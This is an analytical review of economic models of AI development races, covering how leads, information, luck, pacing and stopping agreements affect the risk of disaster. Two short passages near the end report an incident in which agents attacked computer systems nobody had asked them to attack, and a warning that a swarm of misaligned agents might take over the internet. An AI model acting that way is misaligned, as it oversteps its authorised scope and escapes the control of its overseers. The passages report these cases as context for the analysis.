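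Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To win, the trailing team must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it loses, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to it. It will therefore undercut the leader whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader prevents this by choosing a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

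With an e of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. The trailing team could win only by choosing a safety level of about 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff no better than the 0.2 it gets by losing. If the trailing team's capability rose enough to shrink the lead to 0.1, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.2. In an exact tie, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain.

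The trailing team never wins in this equilibrium, so it never causes the disaster itself and is dangerous only because it is close enough to make the leader hurry. In Stafford and colleagues' game, the trailing developer can cause a disaster while still behind, and it becomes safer as it learns. Tied developers in that game also gain little from taking more risk, because the most capable version barely improves their chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the slightest cut in safety decides a tied race. Roussel and colleagues, who also count only the winner's precautions, likewise find that both sides race most often when they are nearly tied.

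Which result applies depends on the technology. Catching up is more likely to help if weaker developers can cause disasters and knowledge makes their systems safer. It is more likely to hurt if only the winner's system is dangerous and a small shortcut can decide who wins.

### Capability, rivals and the cost of losing

μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipped precautions. A team that abandons all safety gains one point of score. If μ is 4, teams often differ in capability by more than one point, so skipping precautions rarely changes the winner. If μ is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on which team skips the most precautions.

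Armstrong and colleagues calculate the chance of disaster before anyone knows which capabilities the teams will have. For two teams, their formulas reduce to these:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 − μ/(2e), or zero if μ ≥ 2e |
| Only its own capability | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ < 1 + e, otherwise (1 + e)²/(3μ²) |
| Both capabilities | 1 − μ/(3e) if μ < e, otherwise e/μ − e²/(3μ²) |

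With some numbers put in, the results are:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 4 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 8% | 56% | 5% |
| Both | 67% | 23% | 42% | 12% |

The risk never rises when capability matters more or when losing is less bad. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With e and μ both at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. But if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because at least one is likely to be capable enough to win carefully. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

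Firms' resources may matter as well as the number of firms. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes the technology's expected arrival earlier. Whether it also makes disaster more likely when the technology arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises another of their results, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

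### Does it help to know the gap?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, each then has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly wins slightly more often, but in half of all cases it would have won anyway, and the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous.

A team that knows it is weak has little reason to take precautions, because it rarely wins and so rarely suffers from skipping them. When teams know only their own capabilities, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. The danger then comes from races in which both teams happen to be weak, whereas with public capabilities it comes from races in which the two are close. As μ grows, races between two weak teams become rare faster than races between two close ones, so public knowledge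 becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. With an e of 0.5, this happens at a μ of about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues call the general problem "the curse of too much information".

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that much of this depends on leaving out luck. In their model, a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. If one state's score is higher by d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, it wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

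Luck makes a close race much safer when both sides know it is close. A small shortcut no longer guarantees victory, so both sides quickly restore their precautions. Luck has less effect on a weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability, because the weak state still has little to lose by being reckless. In an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

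Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore share Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness, but only for highly decisive races. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. Even in highly decisive races, openness may do little harm. At the settings of that example, when luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5 percent whether developers know only their own capability or everyone's, compared with 20 percent when they know nobody's, including their own.

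Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's precautions matter, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. This assumption is closer to the model of Stafford and colleagues. It makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know, because a state's own precautions do less to protect it and so it takes fewer. With the same μ and e, no luck and no knowledge of capabilities, their formula gives a risk of 20 percent if only the winner's safety counts and 56 percent if both sides' safety counts equally.

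### Missiles, satellites and safety warnings

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their results to Cold War cases. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the Americans that they were hopelessly behind. But he offered no proof, and the Americans, who already believed they trailed, built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans' mistaken belief that they were behind had helped drive the race.

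The launch of Sputnik in the same month showed publicly that the Soviet Union had a small lead. The United States revived its delayed satellite project and reached orbit about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not start a race with its rivals. Most countries far behind in nuclear weapons have stayed out of the competition and accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers them help with peaceful nuclear technology.

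These cases fit the model, but they are weak tests of it. The treaty's benefits and the threat of retaliation could explain the restraint even if the size of the gap had no effect. The missile race is clearer evidence of a faster build-up than of neglected safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other races.

The atomic bomb is a better example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and they greatly increased funding and tightened secrecy. On this account, a race becomes more dangerous as the remaining steps become clearer, and knowing that a rival is close does the most harm at that point.

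States in these models can't choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies an AI laboratory that has found a real danger and can choose whether to publish proof of it, so that others can protect themselves. Advanced laboratories find dangers more often, so a rival may conclude from the proof that it is behind and speed up, even though the proof doesn't show how advanced the laboratory is. Ding gives the example of Anthropic, which announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The public record doesn't show whether that announcement changed any rival's plans.

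Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from a faster rival, so they stay silent more often, and the rival takes this into account. Suppose 60 percent of laboratories with proof of a danger are advanced, and speeding up is worthwhile for the rival only if the chance that it faces an advanced one is at least 50 percent. Suppose also that an advanced laboratory loses 2 if the rival speeds up, a less advanced one loses 1, and each gains 2 from giving a warning, not counting the effort of preparing it. In Ding's equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and enough advanced laboratories stay silent that exactly half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories.

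Even so, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident if a laboratory publishes them only to prevent accidents. Because the laboratory would share the harm from an accident, it would stay silent if it expected a warning to add more risk by hurrying its rival than it removed. A laboratory that is also rewarded for reporting might publish such a warning anyway. All this assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, much as Khrushchev had hoped his boast would.

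*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that, in the model of Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities also make it harder for developers to sustain a joint slowdown.

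## Should a trailing developer slow down when only the leading system is dangerous?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a trailing team adds danger by coming close enough to make the leader hurry. Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite result. Their trailing firm does best to develop as fast as it can, and by staying close it makes the leader more willing to slow down. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' leader uses its lead to take precautions, so a smaller lead allows fewer of them. Fudenberg and Koh's leader has to give up its lead to be careful, and it does so more readily when the lead is small.

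### Speed, profit and danger

Fudenberg and Koh use g for the speed at which the safety threshold rises. It lies between 0, a firm's speed when it pauses, and 1, its speed when it races. The frontier pulls away from the threshold at speed 1 − g while the leading firm races, and the threshold gains on the frontier at speed g if the firm stops. Only the frontier's height above the threshold creates danger.

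A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profits by about 7.4, while one more unit for its rival divides them by about 2.7. If both advance by one unit, both earn about 2.7 times as much. Development costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must be greater than α − β, or the profits from an endless race without a disaster would add up to infinity.

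### Why the trailing firm hurries

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, if it ever does. The leader knows this and chooses when to stop racing and let the other firm catch up, by pausing if it is above the threshold or moving at speed g if it is exactly on it. Firms that are level race below the threshold and pace once they reach it. If they are level but above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be too long to be worthwhile.

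The trailing firm's best response to such a leader is to hurry. More capability brings it more profit at no cost, and its steps below the frontier add no danger. Slowing down would also make the leader less willing to pause, because the leader would have a bigger lead to lose. Both firms have the same top speed, so the trailing firm can't catch up if the leader never pauses, but it still earns the most by racing.

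In an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, the hazard rate is 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If two firms start level on the threshold and both race, their profits grow at rate 1, while discounting and danger reduce the expected value at rates of 3 and 0.9. Racing is then worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345, to each firm per unit of its current profit rate. If both pace, profits grow at rate 0.5 but there is no danger, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400.

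Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a small gap. The leader is on the threshold at capability 0.20, and the trailing firm is at 0.10. If the leader paces and the trailing firm races, the gap closes after 0.2 units of time. The table shows what four possible futures are worth to each firm, again per unit of its own current profit rate. (Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise with distance here, but they choose the slope so that racing is worth the same as under a constant hazard of 0.9. They report the leader's values for the first and last rows, and the other values follow from the same formulas.)

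| What happens | Leader | Trailing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader paces, and trailing firm only matches its speed | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Leader paces, trailing firm catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Leader paces, trailing firm catches up, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |

When the leader paces, the trailing firm gets 0.469 by hurrying and 0.400 by matching the leader's speed, and neither choice is dangerous. The leader would prefer the trailing firm to match its speed, because the leader would then keep its lead. But even if the leader loses its lead, it does better than in a race, as long as the other firm paces once they are level. The trailing firm gets most of the benefit from the leader's restraint. Its value is 36 percent higher than in an endless race, while the leader's is only 7 percent higher.

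Once the trailing firm has caught up, it has no reason to keep racing. If it did, it would become the leader, with a rival racing behind it, and could expect no more than the 0.400 it gets from pacing.

The last row shows the case the leader fears. If its rival never paces, a leader that slows down gets a short period of safety and then a race without a lead. Fudenberg and Koh value that slowdown at 0.3396 and racing immediately at 0.3448, a difference of only about 1.5 percent but enough to make the leader race. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects the trailing firm to do after catching up. The trailing firm's current speed is little evidence of that, since a trailing firm races in both cases.

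With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold is willing to wait for its rival only if the gap is less than about 0.29. At that gap, the leader earns about 2.4 times as much as the trailing firm. If a trailing firm stopped to be careful and the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.35, a leader that had been pacing would start racing and never stop. In this model, the leader has to slow down first, and the trailing firm should slow down only once it has caught up.

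*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a more guarded proposal. Anthropic unilaterally committed to hosting outside evaluators with employee-level access, but limits on the rate of progress were to come from coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. A leader in the situations described in the table's last two rows would have a similar reason to seek assurances before giving up any of its lead.

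### How dangerous the technology has to be

Whether pacing can last depends on how the danger compares with the profit growth that pacing gives up. If both firms pace instead of racing, each firm's profit growth falls from α − β to g(α − β), a loss of (1 − g)(α − β). If the leader paces alone, its own progress slows by 1 − g and its rival's doesn't slow at all, so the loss is (1 − g)α. These two losses are the cut-offs in Theorem 1 of Fudenberg and Koh:

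- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in Markov strategies has two firms that start level on the threshold pacing forever.
- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the racing profile and the pacing profile are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

With the settings above, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.0, and racing is worth 1/(2 + hazard).

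| Hazard above the threshold | Racing together | Pacing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.4, both firms prefer racing to pacing, even with the danger. Neither can hold the other to a slower pace, because a firm that races can secure a payoff of 0.417 whatever its rival does. If it races alone, it sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing but may still keep racing, because neither gains by slowing down alone. At 1.2, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never does, because the safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead that it loses.

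If the hazard rises with distance instead of staying constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth just as much. The cut-offs stay the same.

Fudenberg and Koh give no unit of time for these numbers. If one unit is ten years, the firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and their profits grow by 10 percent a year in a race and 5 percent when they pace. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 5 percent a year, and the racing equilibrium disappears above 10 percent a year. The cut-offs are much higher for a faster-growing business. If racing would double both firms' profits every year and g is still 1/2, pacing is an equilibrium only if the chance of disaster within a year is at least 29 percent. The model allows firms to be this tolerant of danger because they lose only their profits in a disaster.

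The result also depends on β, which sets how much harm a rival's progress does. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because a joint race then brings each firm little growth and the firms lose little by pacing together. The upper cut-off stays at 1.0, because a leader that slows down alone gives up as much as before. Fiercer competition therefore widens the range of hazards in which both firms would like to pace but may still race.

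### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Proposition 1 in the same paper covers changes in danger, the speed of safety progress and patience. More danger favours pacing because it lowers the value of racing without changing the value of pacing on the threshold.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. It makes racing safer, but it also lets firms that pace move faster, so they give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong as the first when the hazard doesn't rise at an increasing rate with distance. With a constant hazard of 0.4 and the other settings as before, of the two profiles, only racing is an equilibrium if g is 0.5, both are if g is 0.75, and only pacing is if g is 0.9.

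Still, faster safety research can't always end the race. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, a racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. This is because the distance then grows so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

Patience matters only if the hazard rises with distance. A patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. In the example with the small gap, the effective hazard is 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. At a rate of 10, the same technology would have an effective hazard of only about 0.33, which is below the lower cut-off, so the firms would race. If the danger jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, racing carries the full hazard from the first moment, and the discount rate does not affect the cut-offs.

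All this treats g as a constant, although safety research may depend on how capable the best systems are. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause with a later one and notes that stronger models can make safety research more productive. This favours a later pause, but the growing danger of keeping more capable systems in use favours an earlier one. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the risks, and he describes current ones as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, the safety threshold would have risen very little during an early pause, and the leader would have given up its lead for little gain in safety.

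### When the leader is too far above the threshold

A leader can also be so far ahead of the safety threshold that stopping is not worthwhile. It would give up growth while waiting for the threshold to catch up, and it might not survive until the safe period.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the usual settings, even two firms that are level will wait only if the frontier is within about 0.06 of the threshold. If one unit of time is ten years, that is about seven months of full-speed progress, and the wait would last about fifteen months. If the frontier is farther from the threshold, both firms race forever. A leader with a rival behind it must be even closer to the threshold before it will wait, because pausing would also shrink or erase its lead.

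More danger extends this limit only up to a point. At a hazard of 2.0, firms that are level will wait if they are within about seventeen months of full-speed progress. At much higher hazards, when firms most need to stop, the limit shrinks again because they don't expect to survive the wait and prefer to take their profits while they can.

In a milder case, the leader only delays its pause. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, a leader slightly above the threshold may race a little further before pausing, because the additional capability is profitable and adds little danger so close to the threshold. If the hazard is constant, the leader either pauses immediately or never does.

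Amodei warns that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. On that estimate, the frontier is still below the threshold for this kind of disaster, or close to it. The firms in the model would race right up to the threshold, because they know exactly where it is, and would be able to pace once they got there. Real developers don't know exactly where it is, so if one thinks the frontier is still safe and another thinks it is far above the threshold, both may race, for opposite reasons.

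In none of these cases would the trailing firm reduce the danger by slowing down.

### Strategies with memory

The pacing profile uses Markov strategies, but permanent joint pacing needs the same condition as before even if firms can also respond to past behaviour. Proposition 3 covers a wider range of profit functions but assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. It shows that firms that start level on the threshold can pace forever if and only if pacing is always worth at least as much to each of them as racing. They can sustain pacing with the threat that any departure will start a race that never ends. This threat doesn't work when the danger is low, such as at a hazard of 0.4, because the firms then prefer racing to pacing.

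Part (a) of Theorem 2 shows that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome from a level start on the threshold if the effective hazard is below the lower cut-off and the firms discount the future heavily enough. The discounting is heavy enough if r plus the effective hazard is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 when α = 2 and β = 1. The firms in the example have a total of only 3.4 at a hazard of 0.4, so the theorem doesn't rule out every alternative to constant racing for them, but they still can't pace forever.

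Proposition 2 describes one such alternative, for more patient firms facing an intermediate hazard. The firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. The firm that waits first falls behind but still holds back, because it will get its turn to race. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they take risks that pacing would have avoided, so the arrangement may be worse for everyone else.

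Part (b) of Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date. The bound holds in every equilibrium if safety advances at more than half the maximum speed and r is greater than α. If one firm pauses on its own, its rival still has to avoid a disaster to protect its own profits, and this also protects the firm that paused. Each firm can therefore secure at least the profits it would earn by pausing, and an equilibrium with too much danger would give it less than that.

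### If catching up is itself dangerous

The case for a trailing developer to hurry depends on only the leading system being dangerous. It fails if the trailing developer can also cause a disaster, as in Stafford and colleagues' game, where the developer has to weigh that danger against its prospects if it waits.

A small change to Fudenberg and Koh's model, which they don't make themselves, is to let the trailing firm create a hazard of its own if it races to catch up but none if it matches the leader's speed. Suppose the leader is pacing safely on the threshold. Hurrying raises the growth of the trailing firm's profits by (1 − g)α until it draws level, so it will hurry as long as the hazard it creates is below that amount, which is 1.0 with the usual settings. If one unit of time is ten years, the firm would accept creating a hazard of almost 10 percent a year. The world would be safer if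 the firm slowed down, but the firm would have no reason of its own to do so.

A trailing developer that considers more than its profits may decide differently. Roussel and colleagues give an example in which the winner takes everything, the gap is modest and uncertainty is low. If the leader pauses, the trailing state prefers to pause too once it considers a catastrophe nearly three times as bad as a safe victory is good. They call the result "Safe Harmony" when a catastrophe is bad enough for both states to choose a pause. A government that took the risk of extinction seriously would easily judge a catastrophe to be that bad, but Fudenberg and Koh's profit-maximising firms never could.

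*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a race in which both countries' systems are dangerous. The race runs from an AI that can automate AI engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The follower starts six months behind and always races. As each country learns more about safety, its systems become less dangerous at any given capability, but the follower learns half as fast as the leader. Several settings, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the leader's own development at full speed, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are therefore better for comparing policies than for forecasting.

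The table shows the chance of catastrophe under different choices by the leader. The first three columns of numbers assume that all danger ends when either country reaches the final level, for example because it can then protect the world from the other's systems. The last column assumes that both countries continue until they get there. (Parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

| What the leader does | Total | Started by leader | Started by follower | Total if both continue |
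|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Moves as slowly as it can without losing the lead, with 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk would pass a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
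| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The leader's restraint can still help a great deal, but only if it comes at the right time. An early pause cuts the total risk from 80 to 29 percent, because the leader learns about safety while its systems are still fairly weak. A risk ceiling slows the leader only once its systems are very capable. The follower then catches up with equally capable systems but much less safety knowledge, and the total rises to 97 percent. The leader that crawls forward nearly eliminates the danger from its own systems, but it leaves so much time for the follower's systems to cause a catastrophe that the total is still 67 percent.

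The follower reduces the risk only slightly by joining a short pause. If both countries pause for the first 12 months and continue safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent, compared with 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. The follower's restraint helps more when it allows a longer pause, because a racing follower would overtake a leader that stopped for more than 12 months. If both stop, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause.

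These low figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both continue to the final level, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the follower must still pass through the dangerous stages with poor safety knowledge. In that case, learning more about safety reduces the risk more than a short delay does. When the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the total chance of catastrophe is 94 percent if the follower learns at half the leader's rate, and 62 percent if it learns as fast as the leader normally does. It falls to 47 percent if the follower learns at half the leader's rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. So a trailing developer whose own systems are dangerous has good reason to copy the leader's safety work, even if it doesn't intend to slow down.

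Gan's simulation also adds a reason for the leader to slow first that Fudenberg and Koh leave out. Their trailing firm advances only through its own efforts, while Gan's also learns from the leader, which initially accounts for about 81 percent of its progress. When the leader stops, the follower learns less from it as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise acknowledges that although a company that is ahead has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, its progress also speeds up the whole field.

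It is uncertain how much of the danger comes from trailing developers. Amodei's main example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The spread of incidents suggests that a system doesn't have to be the most advanced to get out of control, although all the incidents he mentions involved companies near the frontier.

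### If the trailing developer works in secret

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms normally see each other's capabilities at every moment, so the leader knows when its rival has drawn level, and the rival can't pass it unnoticed. If the trailing firm can hide its progress, it may already have the most advanced system while the leader still thinks it is ahead. Once the trailing firm has passed the leader, its haste raises the frontier, and the argument that its speed is harmless no longer applies.

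The problem gets worse the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's simulation, computing power keeps accumulating after both countries stop developing more capable systems. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap had not changed. A leader that slows down to let its rival catch up therefore needs to know how much computing power the rival has and how the rival is using it, as well as how capable the rival's latest public system is. Amodei's evaluators, who would have continuing access to a company's training processes as well as its finished models, are meant to provide some of this information.

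## Will a rival answer restraint with restraint?

A developer that pauses while its rival carries on falls behind, or further behind if it was already trailing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask what makes such an agreement hard to get.

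In their model, two firms start level and develop at the same speed. Each chooses when to stop and can't start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Both then keep earning profits from what they have built. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a slightly later paper by the same economists, however, a firm can pause and resume, and a system above the safety threshold stays dangerous during the pause.

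### The rule for stopping

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, and one more month of development would permanently raise the firm's profits by 3 percent but carry a 2 percent chance of a disaster that ends them. Continuing for that month is worthwhile, but it would not be if the chance of disaster were 5 percent. In general, such a firm continues as long as the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress is greater than the hazard rate. The firm's patience makes no difference, because the gain and the danger apply to the same stream of future profits.

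The gain from further progress depends on how advanced the rival is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never makes a firm's further progress less valuable. For example, a firm level with its rival can take a lot of business from it, while a firm far ahead already has most of the business. Under this assumption, if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, meaning a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting point. It goes no further than the stopping point of a firm that always assumes its rival will stay at its current level. Such a firm is too optimistic because it expects every step to put it ahead.

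In one of their examples, a firm's profit is the size of its market multiplied by its share. The market grows as exp(0.3 × the firm's capability), and a firm with a lead of d has a share of 1/(1 + exp(−d)), so a lead of one unit gives it 73 percent. The hazard rate is 0.2 × exp(0.4 × the frontier). When the firms are level, a little more progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 from a bigger market and 0.5 from a bigger share. The ceiling is a capability of 3.47, where the hazard rate also reaches 0.8. A monopolist would stop at 1.91 because it has less share left to gain.

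Neither firm goes past the ceiling, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. Either firm can therefore end the danger at any moment by stopping. The frontier also can't stay below the floor, because the last firm to stop always gains at least as much from progress as a monopolist would.

These limits do not make the race safe. In the example, the chance that a disaster has happened is 44 percent by the time the frontier reaches the floor and 78 percent by the time it reaches the ceiling. The firms would do much better to stop together at 1.01, because joint progress leaves their shares unchanged and raises each firm's profit at a rate of only 0.3. The table compares the payoffs from three outcomes, in the model's own units, using the paper's formulas and a discount rate of 0.1.

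| What happens | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at 1.01 | 5.27 | 5.27 | 22% |
| First firm stops at 1.01, second continues to 2.34 | 1.88 | 7.05 | 54% |
| Both stop at the ceiling, 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 78% |

If one firm stopped at 1.01, its rival would stop at 2.34 instead of 3.47, because by then the rival would have 79 percent of the business and little more to gain. The total risk would fall from 78 to 54 percent. But the firm that stopped first would earn only about half of what it would earn by racing to the ceiling of 3.47, so the only equilibrium outcome is that both firms race to the ceiling.

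That changes when a small lead brings in much more business. Once shares are about 1.8 times as sensitive to a lead as in this example, one firm stops first and the other somewhat later, both below the ceiling, in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot. They prove that when stops are immediately visible, the only two patterns are for the firms to stop together at the ceiling or to stop at different points below it.

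All of this assumes that the danger ends when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists at the level set by the most advanced system ever built. Stopping then only keeps the hazard from rising further. If the hazard is constant, stopping achieves nothing, so the firms have no reason to do it. Even with the rising hazard of the example, two firms at the same level would never reach a ceiling, because each firm's gain of 0.8 exceeds the rate at which progress makes things worse, which is at most 0.4 in the relevant formula. The firms would need some other reason to stop, such as safety research that makes existing systems less dangerous.

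### When a stop takes time to notice

If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a random delay, the rival's progress during that delay reduces the profits of a firm that stops first. The danger also continues, because the frontier is still moving.

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with a constant hazard rate of 1. Each unit of a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. The hazard is twice the gain, so both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop. The values below are per unit of current profit and assume that a firm takes an average of two units of time to notice that its rival has stopped.

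| What the firm does | What the rival does | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Races forever | Races forever | 1.18 |
| Stops | Never stops | 0.74 |
| Stops | Stops when it notices | 3.24 |
| Stops when it notices | Has already stopped | 5.45 |
| Stops | Stops at the same moment | 10.00 |

Stopping together is by far the best outcome. But if the firms stop at different times, the second to stop gets 5.45 and the first gets 3.24, because the second keeps improving its technology after the first has stopped. Each firm therefore wants the other to stop first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and while it lasts, the frontier moves past the ceiling.

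Faster detection shortens the war. The advantage of stopping second shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay, but each moment that both firms keep racing harms them about as much as before, so holding out for long isn't worthwhile. If detection is fast enough, and the harm from a rival's progress doesn't fade as capabilities grow, the expected overshoot is at most of the same order as the average delay, and halving the delay roughly halves that limit.

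When firms are very slow to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If one firm stopped, its rival would probably keep racing until a disaster happened, so neither wants to stop first. In the stationary case, racing forever is an equilibrium when stops are detected at a rate below rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the discount rate, λ the hazard, α the gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. With the numbers above, the threshold is 1/15, or an average detection delay of 15 units of time.

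That is a very long delay. At the threshold, a rival would notice the stop before a disaster only about 6 percent of the time, but a firm would still take that chance because a safe world is worth 8.5 times as much to it as an endless race. Less patient firms tolerate only much shorter delays. If α is 2, β is 1 and r is 3, as in the earlier pacing example, and the hazard is 2.5, the longest tolerable average delay is 0.25. If one unit of time is ten years, the patient firms could tolerate an average delay of 150 years and the impatient ones two and a half years. A firm under pressure from investors to show results this year is presumably closer to the impatient kind.

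Greater danger and fiercer competition each lower the threshold, so stopping unilaterally is worthwhile even when news travels more slowly. This is because each reduces the value of an endless race more than it reduces the value of a brief period of exposure.

### When the rival may never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, no matter what it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and all other rivals rational. The label is a little unfair, since a sensible company that thought the danger was negligible would behave the same way.

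How much trust a firm needs in its rival depends on how it plans to stop. One option is to stop alone and hope the rival follows. With an average delay of two units, the firm's payoff is then 3.24 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if not, compared with 1.18 from racing. Stopping alone is worth the risk if the chance that the rival is rational is above 17.4 percent.

The firms might instead stop together at a time they both expect. A firm that stops on time gets 10 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if not. If it waits until it sees that the rival has stopped, it gets 5.45 if the rival is rational and 1.18 if not. Stopping on time is better if the chance that the rival is rational is at least 8.7 percent.

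These two thresholds create three zones of trust:

- Below 8.7 percent, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and a disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever. Both are equilibria.
- Above 17.4 percent, an immediate joint stop is still an equilibrium, and an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely in every equilibrium. If each firm gives its rival an even chance of being rational, the probability of such a race is at most 4.4 percent.

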